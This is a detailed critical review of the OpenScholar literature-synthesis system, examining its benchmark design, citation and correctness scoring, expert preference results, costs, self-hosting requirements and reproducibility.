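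In the OpenScholar study, PaperQA2 used GPT-4o to rank passages, summarise them and write the answer, so the tested system was partly closed despite its open code. FutureHouse had not released the papers it used in its own work, so Asai and colleagues downloaded PDFs that OpenScholar's search and Semantic Scholar suggested. The PaperQA2 scores they report are for this reconstruction, and they acknowledge that the lack of paywalled papers may have made it less effective.

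The missing collection may matter less to an organisation with its own library. A drug company could give PaperQA2 the papers it already has the right to process, including paywalled ones that OpenScholar's datastore leaves out. The company would still have to choose a language model, and if it chose a commercial one, passages from those papers would go to an outside provider.

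## Testing the claim that it matches experts and beats commercial systems

OpenScholar's two main results come from separate tests. It scored higher than GPT-4o and other systems when answers to 100 computer science questions were graded automatically. To compare it with human experts, 16 scientists read pairs of answers to 108 other questions. Both sets of questions are from ScholarQABench, a benchmark the OpenScholar team built because most existing tests dealt with a single paper chosen in advance.

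### The questions

ScholarQABench has 2,967 new questions in four datasets, all written by people with a doctorate or working towards one.

| Dataset | Field | Questions | What experts supplied with each question |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScholarQA-CS | Computer science | 100 | A marking rubric |
| ScholarQA-Multi | Computer science, biomedicine, physics | 108 | A written answer with citations |
| ScholarQA-Bio | Biomedicine | 1,451 | Nothing |
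| ScholarQA-Neuro | Neuroscience | 1,308 | Nothing |

Asai and colleagues describe the benchmark as containing 208 long-form answers, but 100 of these are rubrics. The other 2,759 questions, 93% of the total, have nothing to compare an answer against, so the team could score only the citations. The benchmark is therefore a much smaller test of whether answers are right than it looks.

Six experts wrote the biomedical and neuroscience questions, using published papers for inspiration. They were told not to worry about whether the literature contained an answer. That is realistic, since researchers often ask questions that nobody has settled, but it means a system can score well with properly cited sentences that don't answer the question.

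The benchmark also includes three older datasets about single papers: 208 biomedical claims to mark true or false (SciFact), 843 yes-or-no medical questions (PubMedQA) and 1,375 questions about artificial intelligence papers (QASA). For the two biomedical sets, the team removed the abstract that came with each claim or question, so a system had to find the evidence itself.

### Scoring correctness

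For each computer science question, two experts who had not written the question searched the literature for about 40 minutes and listed what a good answer should contain. They marked each item as a must-have or a nice-to-have, and the lists averaged 4.4 items per question. They then saw answers from four AI services, including GPT-4o and Perplexity Pro, and could revise their lists. If this biased the rubrics, it probably helped GPT-4o and Perplexity Pro, because the experts could have added points from those systems' answers.

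An OpenAI model, which the preprint calls GPT-4o Turbo, scores each answer. The experts' items count for 60% of the score, and a must-have counts twice as much as a nice-to-have. The other 40% covers general criteria: length, expertise, citations and excerpts from sources.

One of the questions asks which public datasets researchers typically use to evaluate type inference systems for Python, which are programs that work out what kind of data each part of the code handles. The rubric's four must-haves are to define the purpose of type inference, stress its importance for Python, discuss the need for a common way to evaluate such systems, and list the datasets. The one nice-to-have is an explanation of the different methods. By the stated weights, the list of datasets, which is what the question asked for, is worth about 13 points out of 100. A researcher who already knew the background might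 be happy with an answer that scored badly.

Asai and colleagues noticed that their experts often asked for background that the question didn't strictly require, and that language models are good at supplying it. They also warn that developers could tune future systems to satisfy the rubrics without improving the answers.

The scores depend partly on who wrote the rubric. For ten questions, the team scored the four AI services' answers separately with each expert's rubric and compared the results. The average correlation was 0.79, where 1 would be perfect agreement, but it fell to 0.60 without the general criteria, which are the same in every rubric. Each correlation is based on only four answers, so these figures are rough.

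The choice of judge could also affect the scores, because language models tend to give higher scores to text from their own family. This bias would help GPT-4o and PaperQA2, which also writes with GPT-4o, so it is unlikely to explain OpenScholar-8B's lead over them. It could, however, inflate the score of OpenScholar-GPT-4o.

### Scoring citations

The citation scores follow a method from *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023). Citation recall is the share of sentences that their cited passages, taken together, fully support. Citation precision is the share of citations that count as supporting their sentence. A citation doesn't count if its sentence isn't fully supported, or if it doesn't support the sentence alone and the other citations are enough without it.

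Suppose a system writes four sentences about caffeine and sleep:

| Sentence | Passages cited | Do they support the sentence? | Citations that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A and B | Yes, either one would be enough | 2 of 2 |
| 2 | C and D | C does, D is about tea prices | 1 of 2 |
| 3 | E | No | 0 of 1 |
| 4 | None | No | None to count |

Two of the four sentences have support, so recall is 50%. Three of the five citations count, so precision is 60%. Citation F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, as *Learning Fine-Grained Grounded Citations for Attributed Large Language Models* (2024) sets out:

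$$F_1 = 2 \cdot \frac{\text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = 2 \cdot \frac{0.6 \cdot 0.5}{0.6 + 0.5} \approx 0.55$$

This answer scores 55 on the team's 0-to-100 scale. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers, so a system can't get a high score by citing one sentence perfectly and leaving the rest uncited.

Citation F1 doesn't measure whether an answer is useful or whether the cited paper is good. Gao and colleagues found that a system could get an almost perfect citation score by copying its top search result and citing it.

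The team checked the citations for these scores with a 3-billion-parameter model rather than human reviewers. The model comes from *Automatic Evaluation of Attribution by Large Language Models* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2023) and classifies whether a passage supports a claim, contradicts it or doesn't settle it. On 242 examples from Microsoft's Bing search chatbot, it chose the right category about 75% of the time. It did worst on contradictions, which models of this kind most often misclassified as support. Even GPT-4, which was more accurate overall, marked a claimed average salary of $131,930 as supported when the source gave $132,147. A checker with this weakness could easily miss a wrong measurement in a scientific summary.

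The method can also be too strict because it scores each sentence separately, while writers often put one citation at the end of several sentences that all rely on it. The scores are therefore more useful for comparing systems than for estimating how many claims in an answer are sound.

### Results in computer science

The preprint gives these results for the 100 computer science questions. In the rows marked "plain search", the model received passages from OpenScholar's datastore and answered in one step.

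| System | Correctness | Citation F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity Pro | 40.0 | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B alone | 41.9 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o alone | 45.0 | 0.1 |
| PaperQA2 | 45.6 | 48.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B with plain search | 46.7 | 26.1 |
| OpenScholar-8B | 51.1 | 47.9 |
| GPT-4o with plain search | 52.4 | 31.1 |
| OpenScholar with Llama 3.1 70B | 52.5 | 45.9 |
| OpenScholar-GPT-4o | 57.7 | 39.5 |

According to the *Nature* abstract that Price reprints, OpenScholar-8B outperforms GPT-4o by 6.1% and PaperQA2 by 5.5%. These are differences in points (51.1 minus 45.0 and 51.1 minus 45.6). As percentages of the rivals' scores, the leads are about 14% and 12%. The preprint's abstract gives 5% and 7%, which don't match its table. Asai's launch post already gave 6.1% and 5.5%, so the journal's figures seem to be a correction to the abstract rather than the result of a new test.

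OpenScholar-8B's lead over PaperQA2 is in correctness only. PaperQA2's citation F1 was almost identical in computer science and higher on the biomedical questions (56.7 against 50.8) and the mixed set of 108 questions (47.2 against 42.8). OpenScholar-8B was slightly ahead in neuroscience (56.8 against 56.0). PaperQA2's answers averaged 167 words, so a reader who wants a short, well-supported reply might reasonably prefer it.

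Perplexity Pro's result is harder to interpret. It is a paid product with web search, yet it scored below a small language model with no search. The team acknowledges that systems without citations or excerpts tend to get low scores even when the rest of the answer is good. It couldn't collect the passages behind Perplexity's citations, which may have lowered Perplexity's score. On the mixed set, where another language model graded organisation, coverage and relevance out of five, Perplexity averaged 4.15 and OpenScholar-8B 4.12.

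The evidence that OpenScholar beats commercial systems comes from comparisons with one chatbot without search and one search product that the team could only partly score. Both products have changed considerably since those comparisons.

### How much comes from the open model

GPT-4o scored 45.0 without search and 52.4 when the team gave it passages from the open datastore, 1.3 points more than OpenScholar-8B. The preprint gives no margins of error, and a gap that small on 100 questions can't show that either model is better. But the small model's advantage in correctness disappears once GPT-4o can search the same papers.

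The rest of the OpenScholar process raised GPT-4o by another 5.3 points, to 57.7. Most of this gain also seems to come from finding better passages, since removing reranking erased it and returned OpenScholar-GPT-4o to 52.4. For the 8-billion-parameter model, plain search added 4.8 points to ordinary Llama, and the full system with special training added another 4.4. The ablations suggest that the training accounts for only about two of those 4.4 points.

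The trained model, OpenScholar-8B, does better on citations. Its citation F1 is 47.9, compared with 39.5 for OpenScholar-GPT-4o and 31.1 for GPT-4o with plain search. In neuroscience, its lead over OpenScholar-GPT-4o is wider, at 56.8 to 43.5. An organisation that cares mainly about traceable claims therefore has a reason to use the smaller model.

OpenScholar can also use a larger open-weight model, Llama 3.1 70B. With no special training, this model scored 52.5 for correctness and had better citations than OpenScholar-8B on three of the four new datasets. On the mixed set, its F1 was 54.7, the highest of any system tested. This version gets little attention in accounts of the project, but it shows that the open search works well with an open-weight model the team didn't train.

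On the older single-paper datasets, search again explains most of the gain. OpenScholar-8B answered 76.4% of the PubMedQA questions correctly, compared with 65.8% for GPT-4o alone and 75.1% for GPT-4o with plain search. On SciFact, GPT-4o without search scored 77.8%, higher than OpenScholar-8B's 76.0%. The SciFact claims are old and short enough that a large model may have learned many of the answers.

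### Invented references and unsupported claims

The team counted invented references separately, by checking whether each cited title existed. In computer science, GPT-4o without search cited an average of 5.74 papers per answer, of which 4.52 did not exist. In biomedicine, 4.97 of its 5.24 papers did not exist, or 94.8%, which is above the 78–90% range given in the abstract. OpenScholar-8B cited 9.65 papers per computer science answer and 6.25 per biomedical answer, and the team found no invented titles.

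Newer models can still do badly on these questions, according to *Zero hallucinated citations*. The paper, in which Koellinger and Ugot present results for a rival tool, reports invention rates of 59% for GPT-5.2 and 62% for Claude Opus 4.6.

OpenScholar's zero is mostly a result of its design, and it doesn't mean that the cited passages support what the answer says. The team ran its citation checker on the 108 questions with expert-written answers and included the experts' own answers:

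| Writer | Average length in words | Citations per answer | Citation precision | Citation recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 290 | 6.0 | 44.4 | 41.5 |
| OpenScholar-8B | 579 | 21.6 | 42.5 | 43.2 |
| OpenScholar-GPT-4o | 716 | 9.8 | 38.0 | 37.1 |
| PaperQA2 | 167 | 3.1 | 53.1 | 42.2 |
| GPT-4o alone | 281 | 3.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

The claim that OpenScholar's citation accuracy matches that of human experts is based on their F1 scores, which are about 43 for both the experts and OpenScholar-8B. The checker found full support for fewer than half of the sentences from either, even though the experts had copied out the paragraph behind each of their citations. It seems unlikely that scientists who did this got most of their citations wrong, so the checker is probably too harsh. In an earlier study with human checkers, *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023), Bing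 Chat's citations fully supported 58.7% of its statements.

The comparison is still fair in that the same checker scored everyone. It shows that, by a rough automatic measure, OpenScholar-8B cites about as well as a scientist given an hour. It doesn't show this for OpenScholar-GPT-4o, whose F1 is 37.5. The two most quoted claims about OpenScholar therefore describe different versions. The open 8B model matches the experts' citation score, and the GPT-4o version wins 70% of comparisons with their answers.

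### What the experts preferred

For the human comparison, 12 doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers wrote the reference answers. They could use ordinary search engines but no language models. Sixteen scientists, including all 12 writers, then judged the answers, though nobody judged an answer to their own question. Each judge saw a question with one human answer and one AI answer, in random order and without labels. They scored both for organisation, coverage, relevance and usefulness, and chose a winner or declared a tie.

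| AI system | Won against human (%) | Tied (%) | Lost (%) | AI answer useful (%) | Human answer useful (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 31.9 | 13.8 | 54.2 | 69.7 | 83.6 |
| OpenScholar-8B | 50.8 | 12.3 | 36.9 | 72.1 | 63.4 |
| OpenScholar-GPT-4o | 70.0 | 6.8 | 23.2 | 80.0 | 57.5 |

The preprint gives the last column as a difference from the AI score, from which the percentages here follow.

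OpenScholar-8B's answer won 51% of the time and the human answer won 37%, with the rest tied. A rough calculation for 108 questions puts the margin of error on this 14-point lead at about 17 points either way, so the two could be equally good. OpenScholar-GPT-4o's lead of 47 points is far too large to be due to chance.

The 70% preference rate applies only to the version that needs OpenAI's proprietary model, but the launch post gives it for both versions together. The post also gives the number of experts as 20, while the preprint gives 16.

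Adding OpenScholar's open search and checking steps to GPT-4o raised its win rate from 32% to 70%. Replacing GPT-4o with the 8-billion-parameter model lowered it to 51%. The search and checking steps therefore made a bigger difference than the choice of model, but the model still mattered a lot to the people reading the answers.

OpenScholar-8B scored 0.7 points out of five higher than the human answers on coverage, but its answers were less well organised and less relevant. OpenScholar-GPT-4o scored higher than the human answers on coverage and organisation and about the same on relevance. The team analysed 59 written explanations, of which 29% mentioned coverage and 9% mentioned citations.

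The usefulness ratings need some caution. All three comparisons used the same human answers, yet judges found 84% of them useful next to GPT-4o's answers and only 58% next to OpenScholar-GPT-4o's. Different judges may account for some of this gap. A short answer also probably looks less useful beside a long one. If so, the 72% rating for OpenScholar-8B depends as much on the comparison as on the answers themselves.

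Judges spent about five minutes on each pair, too little to check many sources. Asai and colleagues accept that the judges may have responded more to the overall quality of the writing than to factual accuracy. One question in the appendix was about the latest work on adapting a certain type of language model for search, and how it compared with an older type. OpenScholar-8B's answer gave three different error figures for the older type on the same dataset (0.0167, 0.0131 and 0.0156) without explaining the difference. The judge gave it full marks on all three scales and preferred it for its coverage, while noting that the human answer included more recent work. The judge thought the question came from a novice, who would find broad coverage more useful, though a novice is also the reader least likely to notice the conflicting figures.

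### Did the longer answers win because they were longer?

An obvious objection to these results is that OpenScholar's answers were at least twice as long as the human ones. People often prefer longer text, and coverage, the quality that most helped OpenScholar, is easier to achieve with more words. The gap may be larger in the journal article. Times Higher Education reports averages of 1,447 and 706 words for the two OpenScholar versions and 424 for the humans, all higher than in the preprint.

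The team tested whether length explained the judges' preference by having GPT-4o shorten OpenScholar-GPT-4o's answers to 50 randomly chosen questions. The target was under 300 words, but the shortened answers averaged 333, close to the human average of 290. Cutting the text by more than half made almost no difference. Judges preferred the shortened answers to the human ones or called a tie in 75% of cases, compared with 77% for the full-length answers.

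This is good evidence that OpenScholar-GPT-4o doesn't win on length alone, but it is less convincing as a precise measurement because the preprint doesn't separate wins from ties for the short answers. The shortened answers also scored higher on average for coverage than the full ones (4.6 against 4.38), which is strange because more than half the words had been cut. The sampled questions may have been easier, or the judges may have expected less from a short answer.

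The team didn't run the same test on OpenScholar-8B, where the objection is stronger. That model's lead over the human answers is small and comes entirely from coverage, and its answers were twice as long. If length raised its win rate by even a few points, a fair comparison could show a tie or a narrow loss. Having GPT-4o shorten the 8B model's answers might also have improved their organisation, so a clean test would need the 8B model to write short answers itself.

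Judges often said that both the human answers and the shortened ones could have used more detail. The study compares OpenScholar with what a qualified researcher can write in an hour, but a published literature review takes far longer. The team says such systems can't fully automate this work.

### Fields and comparisons that are missing

The expert study covers a few areas of computer science, biomedicine and physics. ScholarQABench has no questions from the social sciences or most of engineering, and the team acknowledges that its findings may not carry over to other fields. The judges assessed answers within their general field but sometimes outside their own speciality, where they could have missed subtle errors.

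A benchmark that relies on experts is expensive to extend. Yifei, Chang and colleagues (2025) argue that this reliance also tends to restrict tests to areas like artificial intelligence, where researchers can easily recruit their colleagues. Their benchmark, ResearchQA, instead draws 21,000 questions and 160,000 rubric items from survey articles in 75 fields. These rubrics are biased toward answers that resemble what the survey writers chose to include, but testing OpenScholar on them would at least show whether it works for a historian or a civil engineer.

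Two more comparisons would have made the expert study more useful to someone choosing a system. Judges never saw GPT-4o with plain search, so it is unclear how much of the jump from 32% to 70% came from OpenScholar's reranking and revision rather than from gains that any decent search over the same papers would provide. They also never saw OpenScholar with Llama 3.1 70B. That version had the best citations on the same 108 questions, and its win rate would show how close a system with downloadable parts can come to the 70% OpenScholar reached with GPT-4o.

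## What it costs to use and to run

The version of OpenScholar that expert judges liked best is also the most expensive. In the preprint, Asai and colleagues put the cost of one computer science question at $0.003 for OpenScholar-8B, $0.01 with Llama 3.1 70B and $0.05 for OpenScholar-GPT-4o. PaperQA2 cost between $0.30 and $2.30, depending on how many PDFs it processed. Times Higher Education reports a cost of 1 cent or 5 cents per review for the journal version. The article's opening line gives the cost of a summary as "less than a penny", which is correct in British money (1 US cent is about 0.7p) but only for the cheaper version.

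The OpenScholar figures seem to cover only the language model, not the index, web searches or staff time that a private copy also needs.

### How the cost per question arises

Companies that run open models for customers charge by the token. The team ran the 8B and 70B models on its own machines, then estimated their cost from the prices of one such company, Together.ai. The basic calculation is

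$$\text{cost} = \frac{p_{\text{in}} T_{\text{in}} + p_{\text{out}} T_{\text{out}}}{1{,}000{,}000}$$

where *T* is the number of input or output tokens and *p* is the price per million.

Most of the tokens are input, because every step includes the passages again. At roughly four tokens per three words, ten 250-word passages come to about 3,300 tokens, and OpenScholar-8B's average answer of 579 words comes to about 800. The estimate below assumes three sentences of feedback, no second search, and a citation check that outputs the whole answer again.

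| Step | Input tokens | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | 3,500 | 800 |
| Feedback | 4,300 | 100 |
| Three revisions | 13,000 | 2,400 |
| Citation check | 4,300 | 800 |
| Total | 25,100 | 4,100 |

*DR Tulu* (2025), a paper on a later Ai2 research agent, lists a more recent price of $0.20 for Qwen3-8B, an open model of the same size, as of November 2025. The paper gives this as the price per token, but the price must be per million tokens, or a single answer would cost nearly $6,000. At $0.20 per million, the 29,200 tokens in the table cost about $0.006. If the feedback leads to a second search that adds ten more passages, the total rises to about 42,000 tokens and $0.008.

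This is two to three times the preprint's figure, since $0.003 buys only 15,000 tokens at that price. The model may often have written fewer than three comments and so made fewer revisions. The preprint may also have undercounted the input. It lists ordinary Llama 3.1 8B at $0.0001 per question both with and without passages from the datastore, although the passages alone should cost several times that. For GPT-4o, adding passages raised the cost from $0.006 to $0.01, as expected. A cent per answer, the lower figure in Times Higher Education, is therefore a safer budget than a third of a cent.

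The choice of open model changes the cost only modestly. With the same token counts and the other prices in *DR Tulu*, an answer would cost about $0.004 with Tongyi Deep Research, an open model for research tasks, and $0.012 with the 32-billion-parameter QwQ-32B. An answer from OpenScholar-8B would cost about $0.002 without the feedback and revisions, which did little to improve its results in the team's tests.

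According to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's summary of the work by Asai and colleagues, OpenScholar-8B is 100 times more cost-efficient than PaperQA2. That matches the bottom of PaperQA2's price range, and at the top the ratio is over 700. Much of the gap arises because OpenScholar-8B uses a small open model, while PaperQA2 used GPT-4o throughout. When both systems use GPT-4o, OpenScholar is 6 to 46 times cheaper. The preprint describes both versions of OpenScholar as "orders of magnitude cheaper", which overstates the savings for OpenScholar-GPT-4o at the lower end of that range.

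### Comparison with a monthly subscription

The preprint lists Perplexity Pro at $0.002 per question, which makes it look cheaper than OpenScholar-8B. This figure is the $20 monthly subscription divided by 9,000, the maximum number of queries the plan allowed per month, or 300 a day. Reading that many answers at one minute each would take 150 hours a month.

The cost per question depends on how much of the allowance a subscriber uses. The table compares monthly bills for one person. Its costs come from the preprint unless the table gives another source.

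| System | 100 questions | 9,000 questions | Questions that cost $20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenScholar-8B at $0.003 | $0.30 | $27 | About 6,700 |
| OpenScholar at 1 cent (journal version) | $1 | $90 | 2,000 |
| OpenScholar-GPT-4o at 5 cents | $5 | $450 | 400 |
| PaperQA2 | $30–230 | $2,700–20,700 | 9–67 |
| Perplexity Pro | $20 | $20 | – |

At 100 questions a month, Perplexity Pro costs 20 cents per question, or 100 times the preprint's figure. OpenScholar-8B is far cheaper, and OpenScholar-GPT-4o costs a quarter as much as the subscription. At 9,000 questions a month, the subscription is cheaper than any version of OpenScholar. Few individuals will reach the 400 questions a month above which OpenScholar-GPT-4o costs more than the subscription.

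The difference grows for a group, because each member needs a subscription. If 50 researchers each ask 100 questions a month, their subscriptions cost $1,000, while the language model costs $50 for all 5,000 answers at a cent each. The group would still need to supply the model with passages, which is most of the expense of a private system.

### What self-hosting requires

The language model has 8 billion parameters at 2 bytes each, so it needs about 16 GB of memory on a graphics processor (GPU). The reranker and retriever add less than 3 GB, so one 24 GB GPU should hold all three and leave some room for the text they are processing. Larger models need much more memory. *DeepScholar-Bench* (2025), an independent benchmark, used four A100 GPUs to run OpenScholar with Llama 4 Scout.

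The index is far bigger than the models. Each embedding has 768 numbers, the length that Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DS Serve*, report for Contriever, the retriever's starting point. At 2 bytes per number, the embeddings for the whole datastore take up

$$234{,}000{,}000 \times 768 \times 2 \approx 359 \text{ billion bytes}$$

or about 360 GB. Storing each number in 4 bytes would double this to about 720 GB. The system also needs the text of the passages to give to the language model. At 250 words per passage, that is up to 58.5 billion words, or roughly another 350 GB on disk.

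This much disk space is easy to buy. Enough memory is harder to get, because the simplest way to search the embeddings quickly is to keep all 360 GB in a server's main memory. An ordinary office computer can't hold that much, but two methods considerably reduce the amount needed.

One method groups similar embeddings, searches only the groups closest to the question, and stores a compressed code in place of each full embedding. *Frustratingly Simple Retrieval Improves Challenging, Reasoning-Intensive Benchmarks* (2025) used this method to fit an index of billions of passages into 456 GB of memory and search it in less than a second.

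Liu and colleagues instead keep most of the index on disk and link each embedding to similar ones. A search follows these links towards the passages closest to the question and loads only the part of the index it needs. They could run more than 200 searches per second over 2 billion embeddings on a single machine with about 200 GB of memory.

OpenScholar's index has about an eighth as many embeddings. If memory use shrank in proportion, it would need roughly 25 GB with the disk method and 55 GB with compression. Actual memory use could be higher, but either method should let a fairly ordinary server run the index.

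Both methods are approximate and can miss relevant passages. Liu and colleagues partly made up for this by collecting 1,000 candidates and rescoring them with a more accurate model, which improved results on all five of their benchmarks. OpenScholar takes only 100 candidates from its datastore, and its reranker can't recover a passage that the first search missed. Anyone who shrinks the index should probably collect more candidates and check whether the answers get worse.

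### GPU rental, staff and search fees

Renting a private GPU makes sense only if people use it heavily. At an illustrative price of $1 an hour, running one for a 30-day month costs $720. At the preprint's speed of 0.9 minutes per answer, 9,000 questions would take 135 hours and cost 8 cents each. With only 100 questions, each answer would cost $7.20, more than most commercial research reports. Paying a hosting company by the token avoids the cost of idle time.

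Staff time can cost more than the model. If a technician earns $40 an hour and spends one day a month on the system, that adds $320 a month, enough to buy 32,000 answers at a cent each. For the group of 50 researchers, the GPU and the technician would cost $1,040 a month, slightly more than their subscriptions, before counting the server that holds the index. With a hosted model, the total would fall to $370 a month plus the server.

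The datastore also needs regular updates. The newer edition ends in October 2024, so a private copy depends on live searches for anything more recent. A million new papers, at about five passages each, would add only around 8 GB of embeddings. Most of the work is finding the papers, cleaning up their text and checking whether their licences allow copying.

Live web searches cost extra too. *DR Tulu* includes search fees in its cost estimates, but the notes on OpenScholar's costs cover only the price of running the language model. An answer can involve up to four You.com searches, one for the question and one for each feedback comment. If each search cost half a cent, a single search would cost more than the preprint's figure for the entire answer.

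A small group could avoid most of these costs by combining a hosted language model with the full-text index that Ai2 offers through Semantic Scholar. It would then pay mainly for tokens and some programming. However, its searches would go to Ai2's servers, so this isn't suitable for an organisation that has to keep its questions private.

### Is it a fraction of the price of deep research?

Price quotes Hajishirzi's claim that OpenScholar costs a fraction of the price of GPT-5 with deep research. Several benchmarks can help test this claim because they record what developers pay per report for deep research tools. Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues (2025), in *AstaBench*, tested OpenScholar's demo system alongside commercial products. Three other studies cover only newer systems: *ADRA-Bank* (2025) used academic research tasks, *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026)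 medical questions, and *DRBench Pro* (2026) professional research tasks.

| Study | OpenAI | Perplexity | Other systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bragg and colleagues | $1.80 | $0.42 | OpenScholar demo system: $0.004 |
| *ADRA-Bank* | $1.76 | $0.68 | Grok: $0.36 |
| *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* | – | $2.22–2.31 | – |
| *DRBench Pro* | $2.13 | $0.56 | Qwen: $0.21; DeepSeek V4 Flash: $0.01 |

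Hajishirzi's claim holds easily for model costs. In AstaBench, OpenAI's tool cost about 450 times as much per question as the OpenScholar demo. ADRA-Bank and DRBench Pro support the claim only indirectly, because they tested a version of OpenAI's tool built on o3, an older model than GPT-5. Even if the GPT-5 version cost a tenth as much as the o3 version, an answer from it would still cost almost 20 times as much as a 1-cent OpenScholar answer.

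Prices for the same product vary widely with the task. Perplexity's deep research cost over five times as much in the health study as in AstaBench, and the health researchers ran it on only 100 of their 268 questions because of the expense. A buyer would get a better estimate of their own costs from a trial of 20 typical questions than from an average in someone else's benchmark.

Published prices were in the same range or higher on 13 October 2026, when Yang, Tao and Huang (2026) checked them for *Idea2Prior*. Google estimated $1 to $3 for a typical task with Gemini Deep Research and $3 to $7 with its Max version. OpenAI had ended developer access to its two dedicated deep research models, based on o3 and o4-mini, on 23 July, so the measured costs of its o3 tool are for a model that developers can no longer use.

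The tool built by Yang and colleagues, which searched for papers but didn't write reports in these tests, used an average of 388,000 tokens per query, about 13 times the estimate for an OpenScholar answer. Those tokens would have cost $6.57 at the old o3 prices of $10 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, or 8 cents at the small open model's price of $0.20 per million. OpenScholar saves money both by using a cheap model and by giving it a few passages and a fixed number of steps, while a deep research tool can keep searching.

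That extra work can produce a better report. In AstaBench, OpenAI's tool scored 79.4, Perplexity's 67.3 and the OpenScholar demo 58.0. OpenAI's price of $1.80 equals less than three minutes of work for a researcher whose time costs $40 an hour. If the better report saves more time than that, OpenAI's tool is cheaper overall, even at 450 times the price. OpenScholar's low cost matters more to someone who needs thousands of answers, for example to screen a long list of research questions, than to someone who needs a few each week.

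OpenScholar is also no longer the only cheap option. In DRBench Pro, the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Flash produced reports for 1.25 cents each when the researchers ran it in their own research framework. The journal version's figure for an OpenScholar review is close to that, at 1 cent. The two figures come from different tasks and don't measure report quality, but a buyer in late 2026 can get a multi-step research agent for about the same price. The 5-cent figure for OpenScholar-GPT-4o is less useful now because it depends on the price of GPT-4o, which few people would still choose.

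### Who pays for the free demo

Ai2 and its funders pay for the public demo. Model fees are probably a small part of the cost. The nearly 90,000 questions sent by the time of the *Nature* article would have cost about $360 at the $0.004 per question that Bragg and colleagues recorded. Salaries must have cost far more, since the preprint credits six people with developing the demo. Ai2 also pays for servers and for keeping the search index available.

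Users have no contract that guarantees the service, so Ai2 could limit or close it if its priorities or funding changed. This would most affect institutions that can't afford a replacement. Ai2 also benefits from offering the service, because it learns from users' questions what researchers want from such a tool. The dataset of 50,000 user questions is now public, so someone with a confidential research idea has a good reason to pay for a private copy of OpenScholar.

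## Reproducing and checking the results

A private copy of OpenScholar keeps working after Ai2 changes or closes the demo, so its owner can go back and check old work. With OpenScholar-8B, the owner can get nearly the same answer to a repeated question, but only if they saved the search results. They can also re-run the published evaluation, although the scores may differ from the originals by several points because a commercial model grades the answers. Finding out why an answer cites one paper and not another is easier because it only requires a good record of one run.

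### What stays fixed and what to record

| Part | Can a user keep it fixed? | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Code, model weights, retriever and reranker | Yes, by keeping a copy | Revision identifier of each |
| Datastore | Yes | Edition and index settings |
| Questions and rubrics | Yes | Revision of the benchmark |
| Prompts | Yes | Full text, with the passages in order |
| Random choices in OpenScholar-8B's writing | Mostly | Temperature, random seed, software version, type of GPU |
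| Semantic Scholar and You.com results | Only by saving them | Queries, results and date |
| GPT-4o, as writer or judge | No | Dated version name and date of use |
| Perplexity's answers | No | Saved text and date |

Hugging Face gives every revision of a file collection an identifier. In early 2025, for example, the page for OpenScholar's retriever showed revision ef4f312. Ai2 keeps the three versions of its paper collection in separate folders, so a new version doesn't overwrite an old one.

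Anyone checking the published scores needs version 2 of the datastore, which runs to January 2023. Asai and colleagues used it for their evaluation because they had built the benchmark and models before version 3, which runs to October 2024, was ready. Version 3 is better for up-to-date answers, but the preprint doesn't report how the scores change between the two versions.

### Getting the same answer again

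OpenScholar-8B writes one token at a time. At each step it gives every possible next token a score, *z*, and the software converts the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

*T* is the temperature, which the team set to 0.7. Suppose only two tokens are plausible and their scores differ by 1. At this temperature, the software picks the lower-scoring token about 19% of the time, and as the temperature approaches zero, it almost never does. An average answer has about 800 tokens, and one different choice near the start can change everything after it. The model also writes the keywords for Semantic Scholar and the feedback that triggers further searches, so two runs can retrieve different passages even if the search services haven't changed.

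The preprint gives the temperature and the length limits (3,000 tokens for an answer, 1,000 for feedback) but no random seed, the number that fixes the sequence of random choices. Without it, nobody can reliably regenerate the answers that the expert judges read. Even with a seed, small rounding differences between types of GPU can change a close choice between words.

The live searches are a bigger problem. New papers appear, and old ones change order because OpenScholar sorts Semantic Scholar's results by citation count and uses citation counts again in its final ranking. So even a question about research from the 1990s could draw on different passages a year later.

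The most reliable procedure is to run the question once with everything switched on and then replay it from saved files:

1. Record the revisions of the code, the OpenScholar-8B weights, the retriever and the reranker, and the edition of the datastore.
2. Choose a seed and run the question. Save every search query, all the results and the date.
3. Save the full prompt for each step, with the passages in the order in which the model received them.
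4. For the repeat, switch off the searches and supply the saved passages.
5. Keep the seed, temperature, software version and type of GPU the same, and process one question at a time.
6. Repeat the run at least twice and compare the texts before relying on the set-up.

Setting the temperature to zero is simpler than managing seeds, but the team tested a different configuration. Leaving out the feedback step also removes the later searches, though this barely reduced OpenScholar-8B's performance in the team's tests.

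This procedure doesn't work for OpenScholar-GPT-4o, because GPT-4o writes the answers on OpenAI's computers. The preprint used the GPT-4o version of 13 May 2024, and Asai and colleagues warn that changes to the service could make exact reproduction difficult. By May 2026, Turner was calling GPT-4o deprecated. A user can save the passages and send them to a newer model, but that is a new experiment.

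Many users don't need identical wording and only want to know whether the same papers come up. For that they can run the question several times and compare the lists of cited papers, *A* and *B*, with a standard measure of overlap:

$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

If two answers cite ten papers each and share six, they cite 14 different papers, so the overlap is 6/14, or 0.43. At the preprint's price of $0.003 per answer, ten runs of OpenScholar-8B cost 3 cents. A paper that appears in all ten answers is a safer starting point than one that appears once, though it could still be wrong if the retriever makes the same mistake every time.

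### How closed assistants compare

A subscriber to a commercial assistant can record the question, date, displayed model name and answer, and measure the overlap between runs. But they can't hold the search results or the model constant to find out what causes the differences.

In the librarians' 2024 test, the same request mostly produced different citations. The test covered only two medical topics and largely free versions of chat tools, so its results may not apply to a paid research tool today. In *Unraveling the Ai2 Asta Scholarly Research Assistant Citation System*, Orduña-Malea and Lopezosa (2026) describe evidence on the stability of deep research tools' citations as scarce. They examine how consistent the references are in reports from Asta, a later Ai2 assistant, which suggests that hosted services from open developers need the same scrutiny as commercial tools.

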